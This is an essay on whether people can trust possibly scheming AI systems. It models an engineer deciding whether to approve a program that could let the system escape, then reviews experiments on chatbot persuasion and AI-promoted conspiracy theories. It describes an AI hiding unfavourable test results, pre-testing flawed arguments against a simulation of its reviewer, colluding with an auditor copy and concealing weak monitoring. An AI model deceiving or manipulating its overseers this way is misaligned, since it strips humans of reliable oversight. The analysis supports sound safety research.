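A common precaution is to start with small decisions and raise the stakes gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that this is the best arrangement for both sides when their interests may conflict sharply and trust starts low. In their model the person taking the advice has the hidden motive, so the result applies to the engineer's problem only by analogy. In one example, the decision-maker has a 10 percent chance of being unbiased, and the two sides interact over ten rounds, with the stakes quadrupling each round. After nine rounds of good behaviour, the chance that she is unbiased has risen only to 50 percent. The tenth round carries about three quarters of the total stakes, and a biased decision-maker always betrays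 the adviser in it. Starting small makes honest communication possible in the earlier rounds, but the adviser still faces an even chance of betrayal in the largest one.

Concern for reputation can also keep honest advisers quiet. Atakan and colleagues describe a model by Stephen Morris in which an unbiased adviser may withhold the truth to avoid seeming biased. In a laboratory experiment by Cooper, Hamman and Weber (*Fool Me Once*, 2020), leaders of a joint investment similarly protected their credibility by passing up potentially profitable chances to recommend investing. An honest AI system might likewise hesitate to recommend a safe program because a scheming one would recommend it too.

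### Arguments and testimony

The engineer can check some of what the system tells her without trusting it. If it writes that 8,051 is not a prime number, that is testimony and she has to consider the source, but if it adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, she can do the multiplication herself. Standard models don't account for this, because they assume that the listener has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows. The engineer hasn't, so she can learn something new from files she already had if the system points out that two of her scheduled jobs will lock the same database at 2 a.m.

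A listener who has not thought of everything can learn from a valid argument even if she knows it comes from an adversary, but she may not spot a flawed one. Suppose an AI system argues that its program writes only to the log folder, that the log folder is on an isolated disk, and that the program therefore cannot reach the network. Until she checks the two premises, she has only the system's word for them. The reasoning is also faulty, because a program can open a network connection without writing anything to a disk. She might well miss this at the end of a long shift.

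If she knows how often she catches flaws, she can treat her own checking as a test. Suppose the system gives a sound argument for every safe program and a flawed one for every dangerous program. An argument that passes her check is then either for a safe program or for a dangerous one whose flaw she missed. By the same calculation as before, she can act on it if she misses no more than three flaws in seven. If she catches nine in ten, an argument that passes raises her confidence that the program is safe to 81 percent. If she catches only four in ten but believes she catches nine, she will lose 0.12 per request on average, whereas she would lose nothing by refusing to listen.

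An engineer who correctly estimates her own skill can still be misled if the system can test its arguments before showing them to her. Suppose she misses any given flaw 10 percent of the time, and the system can write ten different flawed arguments for each dangerous program and try them on a simulation of her. If her misses are independent and the simulation is accurate, the system will find an argument that gets past her for about 65 percent of dangerous programs, and it will show her only that one. She would be safer ignoring the arguments altogether, which is Scott Alexander's policy of learned helplessness, even though she is good at judging arguments picked at random.

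With a loss of 99, acting on the argument would make sense only if she missed no more than about one in 230 flaws, and hardly anyone checks that well. An argument may therefore be a good enough reason to reschedule a database job but not to give a program the means to escape.

### When she misjudges the motives

She can also misjudge a particular system even when she knows the odds. Suppose 60 percent of the systems she might deal with are honest and the rest are schemers. Believing the system she has is then worth +0.02 per request on average (0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.4), so it is rational to believe it, though only by a small margin. If it is a schemer, it will still deceive her. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, concludes that deception of this kind is compatible with equilibrium.

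That small average gain would be some comfort to a company that ran a thousand unrelated systems, because its gains would outweigh its losses. But if it ran a thousand copies of one model, they would probably all be honest or all be schemers, so the company would have a 40 percent chance of losing on all of them at once. The published version of *Lying and deception in games* points out that a sender cannot deceive a receiver who ignores its messages. But a receiver who does this also gives up everything she could have gained from an honest system.

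Knowing that an AI system has its own aim doesn't help an engineer much if she is mistaken about what the aim is. If she thinks the system wants her to run a program, a warning not to run it seems trustworthy because it goes against the system's apparent interest. But suppose the program is a security patch that would close a hole the system has been using. The system then benefits if she doesn't run it, so its warning is no more credible than an assurance from a system that wanted the program run. If she trusts the warning, she will leave the hole open.

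Telling her the system's incentives would help but might not be enough. Chung and Harbaugh found in experiments that making an expert's incentives transparent can improve communication but need not ensure unbiased advice. She may also know the system's goals exactly but misjudge how much information it has. Bils and colleagues model a spy who is a known adversary but may have a secret source of intelligence. To seem ignorant, a spy who has such a source waits before using it, and the target becomes less careful. A system that hid how well it understood the company's network could exploit the engineer in the same way, without making any claim for her to discount.

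### Several sources with one origin

A sensible engineer who doubted the system would ask other people. Suppose each reviewer recognises every safe program but also calls half of the dangerous ones safe. If one reviewer calls a program safe, the engineer's confidence rises from 30 percent to 46 percent, and she still refuses. If five reviewers independently reach the same view, it rises to 93 percent.

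Now suppose that four of them simply repeated what the fifth had told them. She has heard only one independent opinion, so her confidence should be 46 percent. If she treats all five as independent, she will approve and lose 0.05 per request on average. If the fifth reviewer got his opinion from the system, which calls everything safe, she will approve every program and lose 0.4 per request, just as if she had believed the system directly. This can happen without any reviewer lying, for example if they all asked the same AI assistant and passed on its answer in their own words. The politician whose chief of staff, think tank and constituents were all influenced by one AI made the same mistake, and he had much less chance of noticing it.

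Even a small suspicion of a common origin limits how much she can learn from agreement. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the system is behind all the reviewers. If five of them call the program safe, she should be 77 percent confident, compared with 93 percent if she knew they were independent. However many agree, her confidence can never exceed 81 percent, because a dangerous program would still have at least a 10 percent chance of unanimous approval. To reach the 99 percent that she needs when the loss is 99, she would have to bring the chance of a common origin below half a percent. Finding one source that the system cannot have reached, such as a test on a machine it has never had access to, would help her more than asking more reviewers.

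### Setting systems against each other

The engineer could also bring in a second system whose goal is opposed to the first one's. If the company rewards an auditing system whenever it shows her evidence that a program is dangerous, she no longer has to work out what the first system is hiding, because the auditor has an incentive to reveal it.

In the earlier example, a program passed seven tests and failed three, and the first system shows the listener only the passes. With an auditor, she also sees the three failures. She can now reach 17 percent by adding up the evidence she sees, whereas without the auditor she would have had to ask what the system had left out.

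*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between interested parties brings all the relevant evidence to light, as is commonly believed. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the parties' aims, competition may be unnecessary, because she can already infer what a party's silence means. If she isn't, competition is not generally enough, though it works better when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as the auditor's and the first system's are. Gentzkow and Kamenica state that Milgrom and Roberts's result depends on at least one party wanting the facts known, whatever they are.

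This remedy is more practical than threatening to shut down two systems whenever they disagree, since it doesn't depend on both fearing the punishment. But it requires evidence that the engineer can check, and two opposing assurances give her none. An auditor rewarded merely for calling programs dangerous would call all of them dangerous, and she would learn as little from it as from the first system.

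The auditor also has to catch enough of the dangerous programs. If it finds proof of the danger in fewer than four in seven of them, its silence is not strong enough evidence of safety for her to approve anything. Suppose it finds proof in nine in ten, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is colluding with the first system, perhaps because both are copies of the same model. It will then stay silent about 19 percent of dangerous programs, and when it is silent, she should be 69 percent confident that the program is safe. That is enough to approve a routine repair, but far too little if the program could escape.

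Two systems with opposing goals for tonight's program can also have other goals in common. If keeping the engineer unaware of how weak the company's monitoring is serves both systems' goals, neither will tell her, however hard they argue over the repair.

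## Experiments on how far chatbots move opinions

Most people are easier to sway than the theory's ideal listener. In large experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot has shifted opinions on political issues by roughly 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Chatbots are now better at this than champion debaters. In the longest follow-up, however, only about a seventh of the shift remained after ten months.

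### How the experiments work

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people that Britain should build more prisons. They recruit a few thousand people online and ask each of them to rate their agreement from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person either to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for more prisons or to join a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement again. If the average is 58 in the chatbot group and 48 in the control group, the *attitude shift* is 10 points.

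Researchers randomly assign people to talk to the chatbot or to join a control group, so in a large sample the two groups should be alike in every other way. If the groups' opinions are 10 points apart afterward, the researchers can attribute the difference to the conversation. They need the control group because people sometimes change their answer just from being asked twice. The researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later to measure *persistence*, the share of the original effect that remains. If the groups are then 4 points apart, persistence is 40 percent.

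### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest experiments of this kind. British adults each discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The three experiments had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants, for a total of 76,977. Some press reports gave a figure of more than 42,000, but the University of Oxford's announcement, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), also gives nearly 77,000.

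Conversation worked better than a written message. Reading 200 words by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and talking with the model shifted them by 2.9 points more than that. With the larger GPT-4.5, reading shifted opinions by 6.9 points and talking by a further 3.6. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for conversation in two American studies, so the benefit may depend on the model and its instructions.

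Persuasiveness grew slowly with model size. Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, compared with the baseline of 10.6 points that Hackenburg and colleagues gave for the best models of early 2025. Among models that AI companies had tuned in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version that was probably the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

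The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. Hackenburg and colleagues did their own post-training with persuasion as the only goal. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it scored highest. Training a chatbot only to imitate successful conversations did not make it significantly more persuasive.

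Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, though the gains look smaller in points. Picking the best of many replies raised Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, but added only 0.6 to the companies' own models, which started at 9.8. The small model, which can run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company's safeguards on its largest models would not stop someone who used a model like this.

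Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender, party and similar facts. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found that messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were not more persuasive than untailored ones by a statistically significant margin. Neither study tested personalisation based on months of private conversation, from which an assistant could learn much more about someone than from a questionnaire.

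### Many facts, some of them false

The chatbot's instructions also made a difference. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of them. The plainest, "Be as persuasive as you can", shifted opinions by 8.3 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, a gain of 27 percent. Two techniques that political scientists think highly of did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a long and non-judgemental exchange of experiences.

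The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Chatbots that made more of them tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points. They estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44 percent of the differences in persuasiveness between all the versions they tested, and 75 percent among the companies' own models. This is a correlation, and telling a chatbot to use facts may also change other things about a conversation, such as its tone. But the same pattern appeared when they varied the model, the instructions or the post-training.

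A listener can check facts, unlike assurances, but in practice she hardly has the time. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation. In a nine-minute conversation, that leaves about twenty seconds to check each claim, even if the participant does nothing else. Most participants probably took most of the claims on trust. Even the true claims were a selection, like the facts that Yudkowsky's clever arguer chooses to mention.

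Hackenburg and colleagues checked all 466,769 claims the chatbots made, using a language model that could search the web. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

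The falsehoods don't seem to be what made the chatbots persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make facts up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on this paper and on the election experiments below, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A plausible explanation for the falsehoods is that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs short of true ones that help its case. Listeners are still worse off, because the most persuasive chatbots are also more likely to mislead them.

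Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, post-training and personalisation would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them would be inaccurate.

### Voters in three countries

People may hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on housing or transport policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Participants then rated their preference between the two candidates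 on a scale from 0 to 100. In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots not to use facts and evidence.

| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups (points) | Gap when chatbots avoided facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Harris or Trump) | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canada (Carney or Poilievre) | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland (Trzaskowski or Nawrocki) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

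Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing in opposite directions, so it does not measure how far either one moved its group. If the two American chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved its group by only about 1.4 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the paper, put the American effect at 2 to 3 points in favour of a candidate and noted that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. That comparison slightly favours the chatbots because it uses the combined effect of two, and a conversation also takes far more of a voter's time than an advertisement.

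The effect was probably smaller in the United States because more voters had already made up their minds. The researchers' model, which predicts participants' answers after the chat mainly from their answers before it, accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the United States and about 79 percent in Canada and Poland. The effects were much larger on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs, on which few voters can have had long-settled views. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot that argued for legalisation ended up 15 points more supportive than opponents in a control group. There were only 99 of them, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 24.

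Some participants also changed how they said they would vote. In Canada, the share who intended to vote for Mark Carney was 8 percentage points higher among people who had talked with a chatbot supporting him than among those who had talked with one supporting his opponent.

The participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). This counts against the premise that informed listeners give a persuader's claims no weight. Listeners who gave them no weight would have ended up, on average, where they started instead of moving by 10 points, and there would have been no gap between the groups. Some of the gap may be harmless, because people can learn from an argument they had not thought of, but learning from it still means giving the chatbot some weight.

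They may still have partly discounted what they heard. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian data, Lin and colleagues found that people who generally trusted AI more were more easily persuaded.

### From parity with people to a lead over experts

Friends and canvassers also change minds, so AI adds a new danger only if it persuades better, or much more cheaply, than people do. For several years it did not seem to persuade better. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI and human communicators influenced attitudes and behaviour about equally, though AI changed people's intentions less.

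*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found a similar result for language models alone. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, a tiny difference that could easily be due to chance. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Results varied greatly between studies. Early studies tended to find the models slightly less persuasive than people, and the running average rose gradually as newer studies were added.

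This analysis dates from December 2025, but its search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation. Two of the others come from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4 argued about politics with people online. GPT-4 had personal information about them in one comparison and none in the other, with 300 participants in each. Researchers have since cited this study as a sign that conversational AI was becoming as persuasive as ordinary people, or more so.

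Ordinary people recruited online are not very persuasive, however, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also recruited stronger human persuaders for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The paper, first circulated in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. The researchers instructed six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to rely on information. For the human side, they started with ordinary online workers, then held a four-round tournament among 1,154 such workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had won world championships.

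The debaters chose the issues that all the groups used. The researchers paid them to study these issues for about eight hours and offered £1,000 to the most persuasive. After the debaters lost, the researchers gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed them which of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their attitude shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
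|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters | about 8 more hours, with coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead in the table comes from a comparison within a single experiment. By the same measure, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching. Their own improvement was small enough to be chance. No individual did convincingly better than the AI. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments.

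Speed and length mattered most. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants also felt it argued less strongly and taught them less, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

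This fits the earlier finding that more facts mean more persuasion. Across the 13 groups in these experiments, the number of claims predicted the attitude shift very closely. The coached debaters fit this pattern less well. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54 percent, which implies that they made between four and five. The slower AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Either good debaters persuade more with each claim, or something besides the number of claims matters.

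The AI's success did not depend only on typing fast. Even at human speed, it matched some of the best debaters in the world after they had studied its methods, and it would have easily beaten the ordinary online workers. Anyone using AI to persuade people also has no reason to slow it down. The rules may have held the humans back, however. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so debaters could not paste in paragraphs they had prepared in advance. A good stock of these might have closed some of the gap.

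The participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine, so they could not discount claims because they came from an AI. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to whether the partner's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Scott Alexander's learned helplessness is meant for listeners in this position, but few of these participants seem to have practised it.

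### Giving away a pound

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in the last of their experiments. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser, or an AI that discussed something unrelated. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

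Compared with people who had talked about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more. Claude persuaded more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

This shows that the AI's lead extends beyond stated opinions. Earlier research had left that in doubt, because it found that the conversations that change attitudes most are not always the ones that get people to act. But the participants gave up at most a pound that the researchers had just given them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to tests with small stakes still applies.

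### How long the effect lasts

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after a month.

The 2026 experiments have the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, about ten months after the conversation for most of them. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so 14 percent of it persisted. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another pound and decided again how much to give. The experiment had no detectable effect on this second decision.

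A campaign that wanted to change a country's opinions with single conversations would therefore have to hold them shortly before the vote or keep repeating them. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, because these experiments mostly tested each issue in a single sitting. How long the effect lasts hardly matters when an AI system is persuading an engineer to approve a program, because she only has to believe it until she approves.

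The lasting part of the effect helps answer the objection that participants in all these experiments just tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone who was only being polite in November would have little reason to give a shifted answer the following September. But since so little of the effect lasted that long, politeness could still account for part of the immediate shift.

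### What a change in the average leaves open

The researchers paid everyone who took part. Participants in the *Levers* experiments could have collected their fee after two turns, but most continued, so they were willing to talk. However, they had signed up for paid surveys, and the researchers screened out people who would not write properly. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey. Kalla's experiment with arguments slipped into ordinary chatbot use also supports this doubt.

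This matters less for people whose job is to read what an AI writes. The engineer's employer pays her to pay attention, much as the researchers paid their participants, but she has more to lose. A participant who is wrongly persuaded about housing policy loses nothing, and may see no reason to be careful. In theory, the evidence a listener needs before acting rises steeply with the damage a mistake would do. None of these experiments varied the damage, so they cannot show whether, or by how much, real people become harder to persuade when more is at stake.

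An average shift in opinion does not show how many people changed their minds. If a group's average rises by 10 points, everyone may have moved by 10, or one person in five may have moved by 50 while the rest stayed where they were. An experiment cannot easily tell these apart, because nobody knows what a particular participant would have said without the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48 percent of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various human persuaders. But someone who goes from 45 to 55 has switched from opposing to supporting without changing her mind very much, and a few people would have switched without the conversation.

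The average shift in opinion is a reasonable measure of whether an AI could sway an election, but a poor guide to the danger that it might find a few people who will do whatever it asks. If one participant in a thousand had moved by 80 points and nobody else had moved, the average would have risen by 0.08 points, which none of these researchers could have distinguished from no effect.

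## Experiments on whether people discount false or interested claims

A sensible listener gives a claim less weight if it is probably false, or if the speaker wants something from them. A large shift in opinion doesn't show whether people do this, because good arguments can produce one as easily as bad arguments can. To find out, researchers have to vary whether the claims are true, or what the listener knows about the speaker.

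### The evolutionary case for vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance*, a 2010 paper by Dan Sperber and colleagues, gives the main reason to expect people to have good defences against deception. Communication can last in a species only if speakers and listeners both benefit on average. If speakers could deceive at will, listeners would be worse off for listening and would eventually stop, and speakers would then have no reason to talk. People still communicate, so listeners must have had some way of telling which claims to accept. Sperber and colleagues think listeners judge the speaker's knowledge and goodwill, and compare the claim with what they already believe. Even children of three or four prefer to learn from someone who has been right before.

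Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, extended the argument in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He rejects the common view that people believe whatever they hear unless they make an effort to doubt it. He argues that our ancestors became open to new kinds of message only as they got better at evaluating them, so a listener whose judgement is impaired should become harder to persuade. He also argues that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and work best on people already inclined to agree.

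Millions of people believe absurd rumours, but Mercier argues that most of them do very little about it. In 2016 a rumour spread that a child-abuse ring was operating out of a pizzeria in Washington. Anyone firmly convinced of this would have done something drastic, but most believers did nothing, and some left the restaurant a bad review. If people are careless only about beliefs that have no consequences for them, the engineer is likely to be careful when she has a real decision to make. However, one man took a rifle to the pizzeria to free the children he believed were held there, so the inaction of most believers doesn't protect against a threat that needs only one.

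The evolutionary argument implies only that listening benefited our ancestors on average, so a minority of speakers could still have exploited their listeners. The defences it describes depend on knowing the speaker's record and something about the subject, and someone who asks an unfamiliar AI about an unfamiliar topic knows neither.

### Games with human senders

Economists have tested how listeners behave by paying people to play the games in the theory. In 2006 Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang published experiments based on Crawford and Sobel's model. The receiver earned most by choosing a number that only the sender had seen, while the sender earned most if the receiver chose a number that was higher by a fixed amount. As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the two sides' interests differed more. But senders revealed more of the truth, and receivers relied more on their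 messages, than they would in even the most informative equilibrium.

The receivers had good reason to believe the senders more than the theory predicts, because the senders were more honest than it assumes. Both sides earned about what the theory predicts. Cai and Wang explored one explanation, that people differ in how many steps ahead they think. The simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes it. A shrewder sender exploits that receiver by exaggerating, a shrewder receiver corrects for the exaggeration, and so on. A mixture of such people will communicate more than perfect reasoners would. Trusting others a little too much is reasonable among people who often tell the truth when lying would benefit them, but it would be harmful with an AI system that lied whenever it stood to gain.

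Listeners also draw the wrong conclusions from silence. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin gave senders a secret number from 1 to 5, which they could show or hide but not misstate. Receivers earned more for guessing closer to the number, and senders earned more if the guess was high. According to the unravelling argument, a receiver who sees no number should guess 1. Senders showed their high numbers and hid their low ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silent senders unless they repeatedly saw the numbers those senders had hidden.

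In 2005, Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a model of this kind of mistake called *cursed equilibrium*. A cursed player knows how often other people act in each way but underestimates how much their actions depend on what they know. The size of the mistake is a number from 0 to 1, called χ (chi). At 0 the player reasons correctly, and at 1 she sees no connection between what others know and what they do.

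Take the earlier example in which the system can show or hide each program's safety score, and suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the system hides every score below some threshold *t*, the engineer should take silence to mean a score of *t*/2 on average. A fully cursed engineer would learn nothing from silence and assume 50. A partly cursed one makes an estimate in between:

(1 − χ) × *t*/2 + χ × 50.

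A system whose program scores exactly *t* must be indifferent between showing the score and hiding it, so her estimate has to equal *t*. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = 100χ / (1 + χ).

When χ is 0, the threshold is 0 and the system hides nothing, as in the standard theory. When χ is 1/2, the system hides every score below 33. The engineer then treats silence as a score of 33, but the hidden scores average only 17.

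Cursed equilibrium explains why people trust silence too much, but it can't explain why they believe claims too readily. A bare assurance is informative only to the extent that what the sender says depends on what it knows, and cursed listeners underestimate that dependence. There is no such dependence in the engineer's original problem, so she would stay at 30 percent however cursed she was. Someone who believes an interested speaker too readily is making a different mistake, such as assuming that the speaker is the simplest kind of sender.

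Selected evidence would be more dangerous for an engineer who makes the cursed player's mistake. When the system showed her seven passes and hid three failures, the right belief was 17 percent, and a naive listener would have reached 96 percent. If her belief fell halfway between the two, at 57 percent, she would approve the program.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In an early study of chatbots and false beliefs, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which gave each of them evidence against their own theory. Their belief fell by about 20 percent. If evidence works this well, AI might be better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods, since there is usually more good evidence for truths.

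Two years later, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its likelihood from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to talk to a version of GPT-4o that argued either for or against the theory. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but those who heard the case for the theory learned only afterwards that the AI had misled them.

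The researchers ran this experiment three times. In the first, they used a version of GPT-4o after the research group FAR.AI had largely undone its safety training, and told it that it could lie and invent evidence. In the second, they gave the standard model the same instructions. In the third, they told the standard model to be persuasive but use only accurate and truthful arguments. Another AI model with web access then rated the accuracy of all 95,705 factual claims from 0 to 100.

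| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Average accuracy of its claims (for, against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training largely undone | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70, 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77, 89 |
| Standard, told to use only true claims | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90, 91 |

In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief about as much as it lowered it. OpenAI's safety training made no detectable difference. No participant had a neutral conversation for comparison, so the firmest result is the gap between the groups, about 26 points in the first experiment.

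One participant was initially 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The AI cited "classified documents" and said independent laboratories had found barium, aluminium and strontium in air samples. By the end, the participant was 99 percent sure and wrote that everyone needed to stand up and help bring about change.

Few conversations had such a large effect, and the largest shifts were more often towards scepticism. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8 percent of those who heard the case for it. It seems easier to convince people that a conspiracy theory may have some truth to it than to make them certain of it.

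The participants didn't seem to notice that the AI promoting the theory was less accurate. They rated its arguments stronger than those of the AI arguing against the theory (4.1 compared with 3.8 out of 5) and thought it gave them more new information. They considered the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and rose more among people the AI had just misled.

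After these participants had given their ratings, the researchers told them that the AI had misled them. The participants then talked to another AI, which rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. So people do revise a false belief when someone corrects it. But this correction came immediately, from an AI that had read the whole earlier conversation, and the researchers took the final ratings straight afterwards. The experiment also doesn't show whether the rebuttals lowered belief or whether learning that the first AI had lied was enough. The participants don't seem to have become wary of AI in general, since they believed the second one.

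Telling the model to use only true claims weakened its case for conspiracy theories but left its case against them about as strong. Part of the reason is that in about 15 percent of conversations the model didn't really argue for the theory. In these conversations it often began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14 points in this group. These figures imply that belief rose by about 8 points in the conversations where the model did argue for the theory. It misled these people mostly with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Even without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting conspiracy theories still raised belief by about 13 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second.

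This is an experimental counterpart to Yudkowsky's clever arguer, who is not allowed to lie but can leave things out. The instruction also helps only if whoever runs the AI wants it to be truthful. Costello and colleagues present the instruction as a proof of concept and don't expect it to stop someone determined to misuse the AI.

### Paying people to be right

Participants in the conspiracy experiments lost nothing by being wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Each question had two answers, and a partner in a chat window argued for one of them, chosen at random. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or a person paid for successful persuasion. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be human or AI and "may or may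 not be helpful".

People who took the quiz alone answered 70 percent of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78 percent and lowering it to 62 percent.

The partner was as likely to argue for the wrong answer as for the right one, so its recommendation carried no information, which is close to the theory's babbling sender. Anyone who ignored it would have scored about 70 percent. Averaged over honest and deceptive questions, people scored 70 percent with a human partner and 69 percent with Claude, so listening did them almost no harm overall. It did more harm in a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, where quiz takers averaged 71 percent with the model and 75 percent alone. Listening would do far more harm if the partner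 lied more often than it told the truth, or saved its lies for the questions that mattered most.

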